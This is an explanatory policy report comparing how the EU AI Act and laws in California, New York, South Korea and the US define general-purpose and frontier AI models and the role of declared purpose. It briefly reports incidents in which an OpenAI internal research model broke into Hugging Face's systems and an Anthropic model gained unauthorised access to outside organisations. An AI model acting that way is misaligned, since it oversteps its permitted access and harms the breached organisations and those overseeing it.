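Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system on the market or into service, the model counts as being on the market too. The duties for models then apply in addition to those for systems. The European Commission gives the examples of a model inside a website chatbot or a mobile app. So the developer still has the four basic duties, even though the hospitals see only a medical application. The duty to inform companies that integrate the model has little effect here because no other company does so.

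If the developer supplies the model to a medical software company that builds the application, the developer is the provider of the model and the software company is the provider of the system. This holds even if the developer delivers the model outside the EU, as long as the application later reaches the EU market. The developer can avoid this role only by clearly and unequivocally excluding use of the model in the EU. If the software company then sells the application there anyway, it becomes the model's provider and would have to document a model it didn't train.

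The specialised use may add duties at the system level. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a company that uses a general-purpose system to build a tool that filters job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even though it hasn't altered the model. Its duties are added to those of the model's provider, so selling a general model for one sensitive use leads to more regulation overall.

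### Where does the model end and the system begin?

These rules assume that a model can be told apart from a system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, doubt that current definitions allow this. They screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and its variants, many of which described a model only as part of a system. They also found that most definitions in laws and standards were based on the OECD's work, and that successive OECD definitions had made the ambiguity worse.

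A company can specialise a product without changing the model's parameters. It can instruct the model to act as a medical assistant, or connect it to a library of clinical guidelines so that it retrieves relevant passages before answering. The one-third threshold doesn't apply to these changes, because they usually involve no training. Hacker and Holweg would generally leave these changes to liability law and the rules for high-risk systems. They make exceptions for instructions that create a major risk, such as telling the model to produce hate speech, and for libraries with extremely dangerous contents.

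Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the boundary between a model and a product built on it affected who was punished. A court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because it found that components they had added had drawn out the obscene behaviour. In Italy, by contrast, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 partly because of how OpenAI had collected the data used to train the model. It lifted the ban after OpenAI gave users more information. That changed the service, but any personal data the model had absorbed may have remained in it.

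Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture (the structure in which the parameters are arranged), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, the medical company's fine-tuning changes the model, while its instructions and library belong to the system. This would settle most ordinary cases, but wouldn't show which company caused a harmful answer when both the model and the instructions contributed to it.

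The boundary between model and system matters less for a developer that sells its own model inside its own application, because the developer must follow both sets of rules. The European Commission's AI Office also supervises both that developer's model and its system. The uncertainty is greatest when different companies control the model and the system. According to CERRE, the AI Office is preparing guidelines on how responsibilities are divided between such companies.

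### The developer uses the model only in-house

Finally, the developer might keep the model for its employees and not sell it in any form. The model may then seem exempt, because the duties generally begin when a model goes on the market.

The European Commission disagrees in part. It counts a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. This follows from recital 97, which exempts "purely internal processes" only if neither condition applies. The duties would apply if the developer used the medical model to decide its customers' insurance claims, but not if employees used it only to summarise their own meetings.

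AI companies also use their most capable models to help build the next ones, and it is harder to say whether the Act covers these models. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, considers the question open. In his view, the strongest argument for covering them is that a model needs tools and access to data and computers to be useful in research, and once it has these it is part of an AI system. The Act covers systems that a provider puts into service for its own use in the EU, and under recital 97 the model inside such a system counts as being on the market.

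Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly apply to in-house systems built on weaker, narrow models but not to those built on general-purpose models, which are usually more capable and more dangerous. However, the Act uses "putting into service" only for systems, and the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" does not easily cover purely internal use. Recital 97 also exempts purely internal processes, which complicates the argument based on it. Much may depend on whether research towards the next product is "essential" for providing that product, which the Commission's guidelines don't address.

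The Act also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, drawing on the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from research to develop or improve a product. Training a deliberately flawed model to study how it misbehaves would probably count as scientific research, but using a model to make the next commercial model more capable probably would not.

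The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, OpenAI's report found that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš argues that companies can't assume such models fall outside the EU AI Act. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), instead identifies a structural gap, because the Act's duties depend on a model being placed on the market and OpenAI was still testing one it didn't intend to release. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that the Act may not cover future ones.

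The AI Office has since asked OpenAI about the incident and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells a Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents.

The lifecycle rule limits how much a developer can gain by keeping a model in-house. Under the Commission's reading, an in-house model from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale counts as the same model, so it is already on the market. If the developer releases a systemic-risk model later, it must assess and reduce risks across the whole lifecycle, including development before the release. The dispute therefore matters most when a developer does a new pre-training run and never releases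 the resulting model.

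## What happens when a rule depends on the purpose a developer declares?

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems depend mainly on what the provider says a product is for, so a change of wording can change which rules apply. EU institutions, companies and critics have argued since 2022 about how much that wording should count. The duties for general-purpose models depend on what a model can do, so a provider can't escape them by rewriting a description.

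### How a declared purpose makes a system high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can enter the high-risk tier. The first covers products that already need an independent safety check under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, and AI used as a safety component in such products. The second covers a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes ranking job applicants, for example, but not planning their interviews.

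The provider of a high-risk system needs a risk-management system, data governance, human oversight, testing and a conformity check, according to *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* by abeldantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that some customers will also have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it.

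Whether a product falls under the second route depends on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the expected setting and circumstances of use. The provider's instructions, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation all count as evidence. The provider therefore chooses the purpose, but an authority can compare the instructions with sales brochures and the chief executive's speeches.

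This choice determines whether the legal assistant from the first section is on the list. It is listed if the company sells it to courts to help judges research and apply the law, but not if the company sells the same software to law firms for drafting contracts. Similarly, a tool that rates the creditworthiness of individuals is on the list, but one that rates companies from their balance sheets is not, even if the two use similar calculations.

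The provider has to settle the classification before the product goes on sale. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification, because in the European Commission's view a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. Customers are mostly responsible for how they use the product later. If a law firm starts using the legal assistant to rank job applicants, the firm changes the intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The original company keeps its lighter duties, as long as its own materials never offered the product for recruitment.

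### Why regulate uses?

Much of the harm that high-risk rules address comes from the setting where people use a system. The same language model that spoils a dinner by misreading a recipe could leave a family without a home by misreading an application for housing benefit. Rules based on use can put the heaviest duties on the housing case and none on the recipe case.

When a model has a defined use, a regulator also knows what to test. It can check, for example, whether a recruitment tool gives equally qualified men and women similar scores. A general model has no single task or typical user, and its developer may not know what customers do with it, so it is hard to say what error rate is acceptable. Wang, Selbst, Barocas and Venkatasubramanian likewise argue that a general model is a poor target for regulation.

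Uses also change more slowly than technology. Employers ranked job applicants before language models existed and will probably still do so when developers build AI differently. A rule about ranking applicants doesn't need a new threshold each time training methods improve.

But the company that chooses the use often can't repair the model. A recruitment firm might discover that its tool underrates applicants with foreign names when only the model's developer has the data and parameters needed to correct this. Some dangers also don't correspond to any use a company would declare. A chatbot could be good at planning cyberattacks, for example, and a list of declared purposes wouldn't show it. The Act's separate tier for general-purpose models addresses both problems, and abeldantas wants regulators to apply the two tiers in parallel, without trading one off against the other.

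### The exclusion clause of 2022

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not mention general-purpose AI. A developer that sold a model for no particular purpose had no high-risk duties, while a small company that adapted the model for recruitment had all of them, including some it might not be able to fulfil without the developer's help.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, tried to correct this in the negotiating position it adopted in December 2022. Its Article 4b would have extended many of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, with the details to follow in a later act. But under Article 4c, the requirements would not apply if the provider had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in the instructions or other information accompanying the system.

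The clause required the provider to make the exclusion in good faith, and the exclusion failed if the provider had sufficient reason to think that customers might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse also had to take proportionate steps to stop it.

How many providers the clause would have exempted depended on what counted as "sufficient reasons". Any developer of a popular chatbot can guess that some employer will ask it to pick the best three candidates from a pile of CVs. If that guess had been enough, almost no general-purpose provider could have used the exemption, but if authorities had required evidence of actual misuse, a single sentence in the instructions would have protected most providers, at least at first.

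In April 2023, more than 50 experts and organisations signed a policy brief, *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded From the EU's AI Act*, published by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. They argued that a standard legal disclaimer should not free developers from responsibility. They thought this would leave the duties with downstream companies that lacked the resources and access to deal with the risks.

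OpenAI feared the opposite result, that the wording under discussion would capture all its general-purpose systems by default. In September 2022 it told EU officials that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not high-risk by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways, according to a document published in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). Fourteen industry organisations also asked the European Parliament to keep the original proposal's risk-based approach and to divide responsibilities "properly along the value chain" (Mangin, *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament*).

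The final Act contains neither Article 4b nor the exclusion clause. Legislators replaced them with the duties for general-purpose models, which a provider can't remove by excluding high-risk uses. But Article 25(2) contains a smaller version of the exclusion. When a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally cooperate and supply information and technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that customers must not make such a change.

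A written exclusion can therefore still spare a developer some work, though much less than under the 2022 text. The customer still has all the duties of a new provider, but gets less of the help it would need to fulfil them. If the system contains a general-purpose model, the model's provider must still give integrators the basic documentation described earlier.

### Paragraph 12 of the 2026 draft guidelines

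Article 3(12) doesn't specify what happens when a provider offers a product for every use. The European Commission proposed an answer in paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, so the system would be high-risk. This would apply "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

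A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's presentation, examples or product positioning promote the uses that it excludes. The provider has to describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials. Suppose that three companies build assistants on the same model:

| How the company presents its assistant | Likely result under paragraph 12 |
|---|---|
| "Helps with every task in your organisation", with no limits on use | High-risk |
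| The terms of service forbid ranking job applicants, but the website features a customer who does it | High-risk |
| A drafting tool for law firms; all materials exclude recruitment and the other listed uses | Probably not high-risk |

The third company's assistant may rank applicants as well as the other two, but it avoids the high-risk tier because the company declared a specific purpose and kept to it. Paragraph 12 therefore disadvantages providers that describe their systems vaguely and benefits those that apply a domain label consistently.

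The second case could affect many existing products. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes the paragraph as effectively creating a presumption against broadly marketed systems. The law firm notes that many providers promote their tools for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which touch areas on the high-risk list. These providers may have to change their marketing or drop their disclaimers.

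### The dispute over paragraph 12

The software trade association BSA objects in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that the Commission's paragraph turns the Act's "intended-purpose test into a capability test". BSA argues that because general-purpose systems can serve many purposes, no provider can technically block every high-risk use it can foresee. It concludes that all such systems would become high-risk, and it wants the Commission to delete the reference to feasible and foreseeable uses.

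BSA had proposed an alternative two months earlier in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). It asked the Commission to take contracts and acceptable-use policies into account and to give examples of when they limit use well enough. If a customer used the system in a high-risk way despite those limits, the customer alone would be responsible. BSA pointed out that the original provider may be unable to control or even see such use.

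In reply, abeldantas calls the industry argument a straw man. On his reading, ability alone doesn't make a system high-risk unless the provider also presents it as suitable for anything and fails to exclude the high-risk uses. He adds that providers can restrict their models when they want to, as they do when they train chatbots to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. A provider can comply with the high-risk rules for the relevant parts, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that actually blocks those uses.

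The wording of paragraph 12 supports him on the main point. Its first condition concerns how the provider presents the system, and a provider whose materials consistently exclude high-risk uses doesn't meet that condition, however capable the system is. BSA overstates the case when it says that providers must prevent every such use.

BSA's argument about foreseeability is better. Two paragraphs earlier, the Commission distinguishes the intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside it. A provider can foresee a use without intending it, so foreseeability alone can't show intention. The words "in particular" leave unclear how much weight the Commission would give foreseeability. Deleting the sentence, as BSA asks, would remove this ambiguity without weakening the rule against contradictory marketing.

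Paragraph 12 requires clear and consistent descriptions, but not the technical barriers that both sides also discuss. A provider could apparently satisfy it without training the model to refuse anything, as long as its marketing didn't contradict the exclusion.

Requiring refusals would be harder than the bomb-making comparison suggests. Few customers have an honest reason to ask for a bomb recipe, but ranking ten CVs takes much the same skills as ranking ten suppliers. A model that refused to rank CVs but still ranked suppliers would be easy to fool, since a user could remove the word "applicant" from the request. A provider might do better to monitor how business customers use the product, although that would raise privacy concerns.

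The Commission does not appear to have published the final guidelines yet. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and BSA was still addressing a draft in September. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Commission has until August 2027 to publish them. The rules for listed uses start to apply only a few months later, on 2 December 2027.

Industry and the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-society group, both want the draft revised. The group warned that several of the examples could lead to inconsistent application, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, so a provider could still argue in court that paragraph 12 goes further than Article 3(12).

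### The exemption for a "narrow procedural task"

Under Article 6(3), a system on the high-risk list can still avoid the high-risk duties if its provider shows that it meets one of four conditions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for a later assessment.

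"Narrow" here describes the system's role in a decision. It doesn't describe the abilities of the model inside, so a tool built on one of the most capable language models could qualify if it only sorts files. The European Commission gives examples from schools, border control and other fields, and those about visa applications show where it draws the line:

| What the tool does with visa applications | Narrow procedural task? |
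|---|---|
| Converts scanned documents into text and files them in fixed folders | Yes |
| Marks exact duplicates | Yes |
| Flags incomplete forms so that applicants can correct them | Probably |
| Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" | No |
| Assesses an applicant's credibility | No |

The first three tasks leave the official to assess the substance of the application. Labelling a document "less useful" involves a judgement about the evidence, even though it may look like more sorting, and a busy official may never read the documents given that label.

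A company might try to exploit the exemption by splitting a high-risk product into parts that look harmless. One tool could extract qualifications from CVs, a second could compare them with the job description, and a third could rank the results. Under the draft guidelines, authorities would assess the three together, because their joint output materially influences who gets an interview. The same applies to AI agents that divide a task among themselves.

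BSA also objects to this rule, fearing that a company selling a simple document sorter would take on high-risk duties because a customer built the sorter into a recruitment system. The Commission's draft does not clearly say who would be responsible in that case. It exempts procedural functions that are "genuinely separable" and don't feed into the decision, but the sorter's maker may not know what the customer has connected to it. BSA proposes following Article 25 and holding the company that created the high-risk combination responsible. This would protect the sorter's maker without reopening the loophole for a company that splits up its own product.

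A system that profiles people can never use the exemption, whatever its design. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's work performance, health or reliability, so most tools that score individuals do not qualify. The Commission also intends to read the four conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. Before the product goes on sale, the provider must record the intended purpose, explain which condition the product meets and why it doesn't profile anyone, and register the product in the EU database. National authorities can ask for the assessment, overrule it and order corrections. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a product to get around the rules.

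### How medical-device law treats declared purpose

Regulators have long used a similar test to decide whether a product is a medical device. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 defines a device's intended purpose as the use the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions, in promotional and sales materials, and in its clinical evaluation. The AI Act's definition is very similar, so decisions about medical products give some idea of how courts and authorities might judge an AI provider's description.

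In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a system that recorded electrical activity in the human brain. BioSemi sold it without certification as a medical device and said it was not intended for medical use. Its competitor Brain Products argued that doctors could use the system for diagnosis. The Court held that a product of this kind is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, even if it could be used for diagnosis.

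That decision, made under an earlier medical-device law, would help the maker of a versatile AI product if the product's declared purpose is limited and consistent. A manufacturer that denies a medical purpose in the instructions but promises a diagnosis in its advertisements would not benefit, because the current definition also covers advertisements.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks at a wider range of evidence. Its regulation refers to the "objective intent" of those responsible for a product's labelling. The agency can infer this intent from labels, advertising and spoken statements, as well as from the product's design and the circumstances in which a company distributes it.

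In July 2025 the FDA applied this approach to WHOOP, which sells a fitness wristband with an AI coach. WHOOP had added a feature that estimated blood pressure from the wristband's readings, and described it as a wellness tool not meant to diagnose disease. The FDA replied in a warning letter that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that WHOOP needed authorisation to sell the feature. WHOOP publicly disagreed and kept the feature available.

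The FDA gave more weight to what the feature did than to the disclaimer. This worked because a blood-pressure reading has an obvious medical use. A chatbot that can discuss symptoms, write poems and rank job applicants has no single obvious purpose, so an authority would learn less about the provider's intention from what the chatbot can do. Its marketing would probably be better evidence.

In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on wellness products to allow some non-invasive wearables to estimate blood pressure without authorisation, if the company offers them only for wellness and meets several other conditions. WHOOP's argument had become much stronger within six months, although the technology was essentially the same.

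In the EU, a company that convinces the authorities that its AI health software is for general wellness avoids the rules for medical devices. The software also doesn't enter the AI Act's high-risk tier through the medical-device route, which covers only devices that need an independent assessment. A chatbot that explains blood-test results could therefore avoid both sets of rules if its maker succeeded in presenting it as a wellness coach.

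## Where do laws outside the EU draw the line?

According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), only the EU regulated general-purpose AI separately from other AI as of October 2024. Since then, California, New York and South Korea have passed laws for advanced models, and the US president and members of Congress have drawn up their own definitions. The wording differs enough that one law may cover a model that another leaves out.

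AI laws use different tests to decide whether they cover a company's model that is among the world's best at coding or scientific research. In the EU, the test is the range of tasks the model can perform competently. Elsewhere, coverage can depend on what the company meant to build, how much compute the company used, or how well the model breaks into computers.

### California: "designed for generality of output"

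California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model must be "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". The law does not cover a model that fails any of these three conditions, however much compute was used to train it.

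SB 53's compute threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would take about 24 days to reach it at the rate of the Commission's reference model described earlier. Chun and colleagues report that the EU settled on 10^25 as a compromise between institutions that wanted 10^24 and 10^26, the figure California chose. A general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore subject to the full systemic-risk duties in the EU but to none under SB 53.

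Above the threshold, every developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and notify the state of serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

SB 53's conditions on data and adaptability are close to the EU definition, and most coding models would meet them. These models usually learn from ordinary text as well as code, because they have to understand instructions in plain English, and further training can adapt them to other work. The EU has no counterpart to SB 53's design condition, which concerns what the developer set out to build. SB 53 could therefore treat two models with the same abilities differently if one company intended to build an all-purpose assistant and the other a coding assistant.

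Suppose the company trains its coding model from scratch on code and general text. All its planning documents are about software, and it tunes the model to write programs and fix bugs. The finished model can also draft a contract or discuss a diagnosis, because the general text covered law and medicine. In the EU, these abilities would count towards classifying the model as general-purpose. In California, the company could truthfully say that it designed the model to produce software and that its other abilities were a by-product.

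The company might still lose in court. SB 53 doesn't define "generality of output", and a model that answers plain-language requests with code, explanations and plans is arguably designed for general output. The legislature also listed AI-enabled hacking among the catastrophic risks that motivated the law, so a court may doubt that lawmakers meant to leave out the best model for writing attack software. But the company would have a serious argument, which it wouldn't have under the EU definition.

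Relabeling alone helps a company much less when the law uses the word "designed", because a new description on the website can't change how the developer designed the model. Training records and internal messages would show what the company was aiming for.

The design condition is also little help to a developer that fine-tunes its own frontier model for coding. SB 53 adds the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. The developer must publish a new report before it releases "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report must state the model's intended uses, but the developer has to publish it whatever those uses are.

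If another company does the fine-tuning, it probably has no duties, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also finds that SB 53 and New York's law place obligations only on model developers.

Training data may determine whether SB 53 covers a science model. A company that trained a model only on protein sequences could truthfully say that the data set wasn't broad. SB 53 has no separate threshold for such models, unlike President Biden's since-revoked Executive Order 14110, which set a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A chemistry assistant built on a general language model would meet the data condition, so its developer would have to rely on the argument about design.

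California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of "foundation model", which contains the design condition. The department must also consider whether people other than the developer can verify that the law covers a model. The design condition is hard for outsiders to verify. They can test what a model does and sometimes estimate its compute, but they rarely see the documents that show what its developer intended.

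### New York's two definitions

New York's original definition set no condition on how a model was designed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

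The original text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, covered any "artificial intelligence model" trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, whether or not the model was general-purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that it also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. The company with the coding model could not have avoided the rules by arguing that the model was narrow or designed for one field.

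The original definition had a different weakness, because it depended on the price of computing. At the Commission's reference rate, 10^26 operations take about 57 million hours on H100 chips. The law would have covered a model trained with that much computing at $2 an hour, or $114 million in total, but not at $1.50 an hour, or $85 million. The developer also assessed the cost itself, though its assessment had to be reasonable.

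The amended law drops the cost test and the clause on distillation. The New York State Senate's text now defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its three conditions for a foundation model match California's word for word. Hochul signed the original law on the condition that lawmakers agree to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), another law firm's summary. Companies can now follow one definition in both states, but the change also gave the coding company two new arguments.

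One is the argument about design. The other concerns distillation, and an example shows how much the dropped clause mattered. Suppose the company distils a frontier model into a coding model with 70 billion parameters, using 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^24 operations

At $2 an hour, this would cost about $9.6 million. The original law would have covered the model. But its compute is less than a tenth of the amended law's threshold, so the company could truthfully say it isn't a frontier model, unless a court treated distillation as a "material modification" of the larger model.

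New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. The office will therefore know which companies accept that the law covers them, but a company that believes its only large model falls outside the definition will file nothing, much as in the EU.

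A company also has less to gain from staying outside New York's law than from staying outside the EU's. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with up to 3% in the EU.

California's approach could spread to federal law. A federal bill from July 2026, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan), also defines a frontier model as a foundation model above 10^26 operations. According to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would displace California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, closely follows the same state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.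 If Congress also adopted California's meaning of "foundation model", the dispute about design would become national.

### South Korea and the other "middle powers"

South Korea's AI Basic Act of 2025 and its implementing decree give a developer less room to argue about how broad a model is. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found four relevant definitions in Korean rules. Between them, the definitions refer to a system's scale, its training on large amounts of unlabelled data, how advanced it is and its potential impact, but none refers to the ability to perform a variety of tasks.

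Korea uses a compute threshold, but it also lets the authorities designate systems and tests where a system is used. A developer whose coding model is above the threshold therefore couldn't avoid the rules by showing that the model only codes. Korea's risk-management duties also apply to "AI business operators", which include companies that deploy a model as well as those that develop one. A firm that adapts someone else's model for hospitals could have duties in Korea that it wouldn't have in California.

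Korea is unusual in this. Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and nineteen individual jurisdictions, including Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. They chose places that are influential in AI policy but have no frontier developer, using California's threshold of 10^26 operations to define the frontier. Published estimates put the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere below that threshold.

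The researchers read laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft bills published up to 30 July 2026. Of the 101 documents within their scope, 42 defined general-purpose AI or something close to it, and the researchers recorded 52 definitions in all. All of the twenty jurisdictions except Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had at least one definition.

Just over two thirds of the definitions don't mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Many list kinds of content instead, and eighteen define only "generative AI", which they identify by what it produces. Some jurisdictions have both types of definition, and eleven of the twenty have at least one that mentions a variety of tasks.

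Developers can't easily use a domain label to avoid a definition based on output. A coding model or a medical chatbot generates text whatever its developer calls it. The song-writing model that the European Commission excludes as narrow would be generative AI under almost any of these definitions. A science model that only predicts whether a molecule is toxic might be outside them, because it produces a score rather than new content.

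But these definitions cover weak models as well as powerful ones and seldom impose heavy duties. Only five binding instruments in the study define general-purpose AI or one of its subclasses. The other fifteen don't define the class, and their obligations fall mostly on companies that use or distribute AI. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty outside the EU for a model developer to have its model evaluated. In most of these places, a developer has little reason to claim its model is narrow, because classifying it as general-purpose would add few duties.

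The figures apply only to this sample, because the researchers picked the jurisdictions deliberately. They also built their list of features partly from the EU AI Act, which helps explain why only the EU's definitions include all of them. The study leaves out the United States and China, where the leading developers are. In 2024 Chun and colleagues described China's rules as a series of measures for particular uses, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI.

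### The US executive order and its secret test

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which identifies advanced models by their cyber capabilities and sets no compute threshold. It instructs several agencies to develop classified tests of these capabilities and decide how well a model must do on them to qualify as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency designates the models after consulting other officials.

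Of all these definitions, this one comes closest to measuring danger directly. It doesn't matter what data the developer used, how many other tasks the model can do or what the developer designed it for. Finding and exploiting a security flaw is largely a programming task, so the tests should pick out an excellent coding model, and its developer could not truthfully rely on a narrow label. The developer of a biology model that is bad at hacking could still rely on one, because the order doesn't mention tests for any other danger.

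A developer can calculate its training compute before training starts, but it can't check its model against a classified benchmark without going to the government. Outsiders can't check the test result or see whether the threshold has changed. However, the order allows agencies to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", and developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development.

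The framework built on this definition is voluntary. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise a compulsory licence or approval for new models. A company can decline to take part, so it doesn't need to argue that its model is narrow.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

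Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department has set rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

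The Sanders bill defines a system as superintelligent if it outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A model that writes better software than any human but is mediocre at everything else doesn't meet the first definition.

The sponsors' one-page summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a broader ban. It covers systems that match or exceed humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which is easier to satisfy than "most". It also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, which would stop a developer from hiding a general model behind a filter and calling the result narrow.

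Another of the bill's bans matters more to the coding company. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and having any one of them would be enough for a system to be banned. The first is the ability to automate AI research and development or "greatly accelerate" it. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

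AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and reading the results. A coding model could therefore have the first trait even if it knew nothing about law, medicine or cooking, and calling it a specialist wouldn't change that. A model that only designs molecules probably wouldn't have the trait. But Stan reports that the bill's section-by-section summary defines advanced AI by compute alone, so the pause would still apply to the molecule model, or even a weather model, if its training took 10^25 operations or more.

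Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, objects that it would outlaw models already in use. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is almost exactly the first trait. The magazine also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Doubling the pace may or may not count as "greatly" accelerating research, but a model that automates research would qualify either way.

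Casar may not see this as a defect, since he wants to stop AI from building better AI. In November he called for a shorter bill aimed only at that, and when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing text. It is harder to decide where the trait begins. A tool that completes lines of code saves AI researchers some time, while an agent that runs a whole research project may replace them, and the quoted words don't specify how much help in between is too much. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so a company that guessed wrong about its coding model could not always defend itself by saying it hadn't meant to break the law.

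### The definitions compared

The table includes the EU's definition for comparison. The last column lists words from the definitions, not from the duties that follow.

| Law or proposal | What brings a model in | Must the model be general? | Words about purpose or design |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Competence at a wide range of tasks; systemic risk presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | None |
| California, SB 53 | Foundation model above 10^26 operations | Yes | "Designed for generality of output" |
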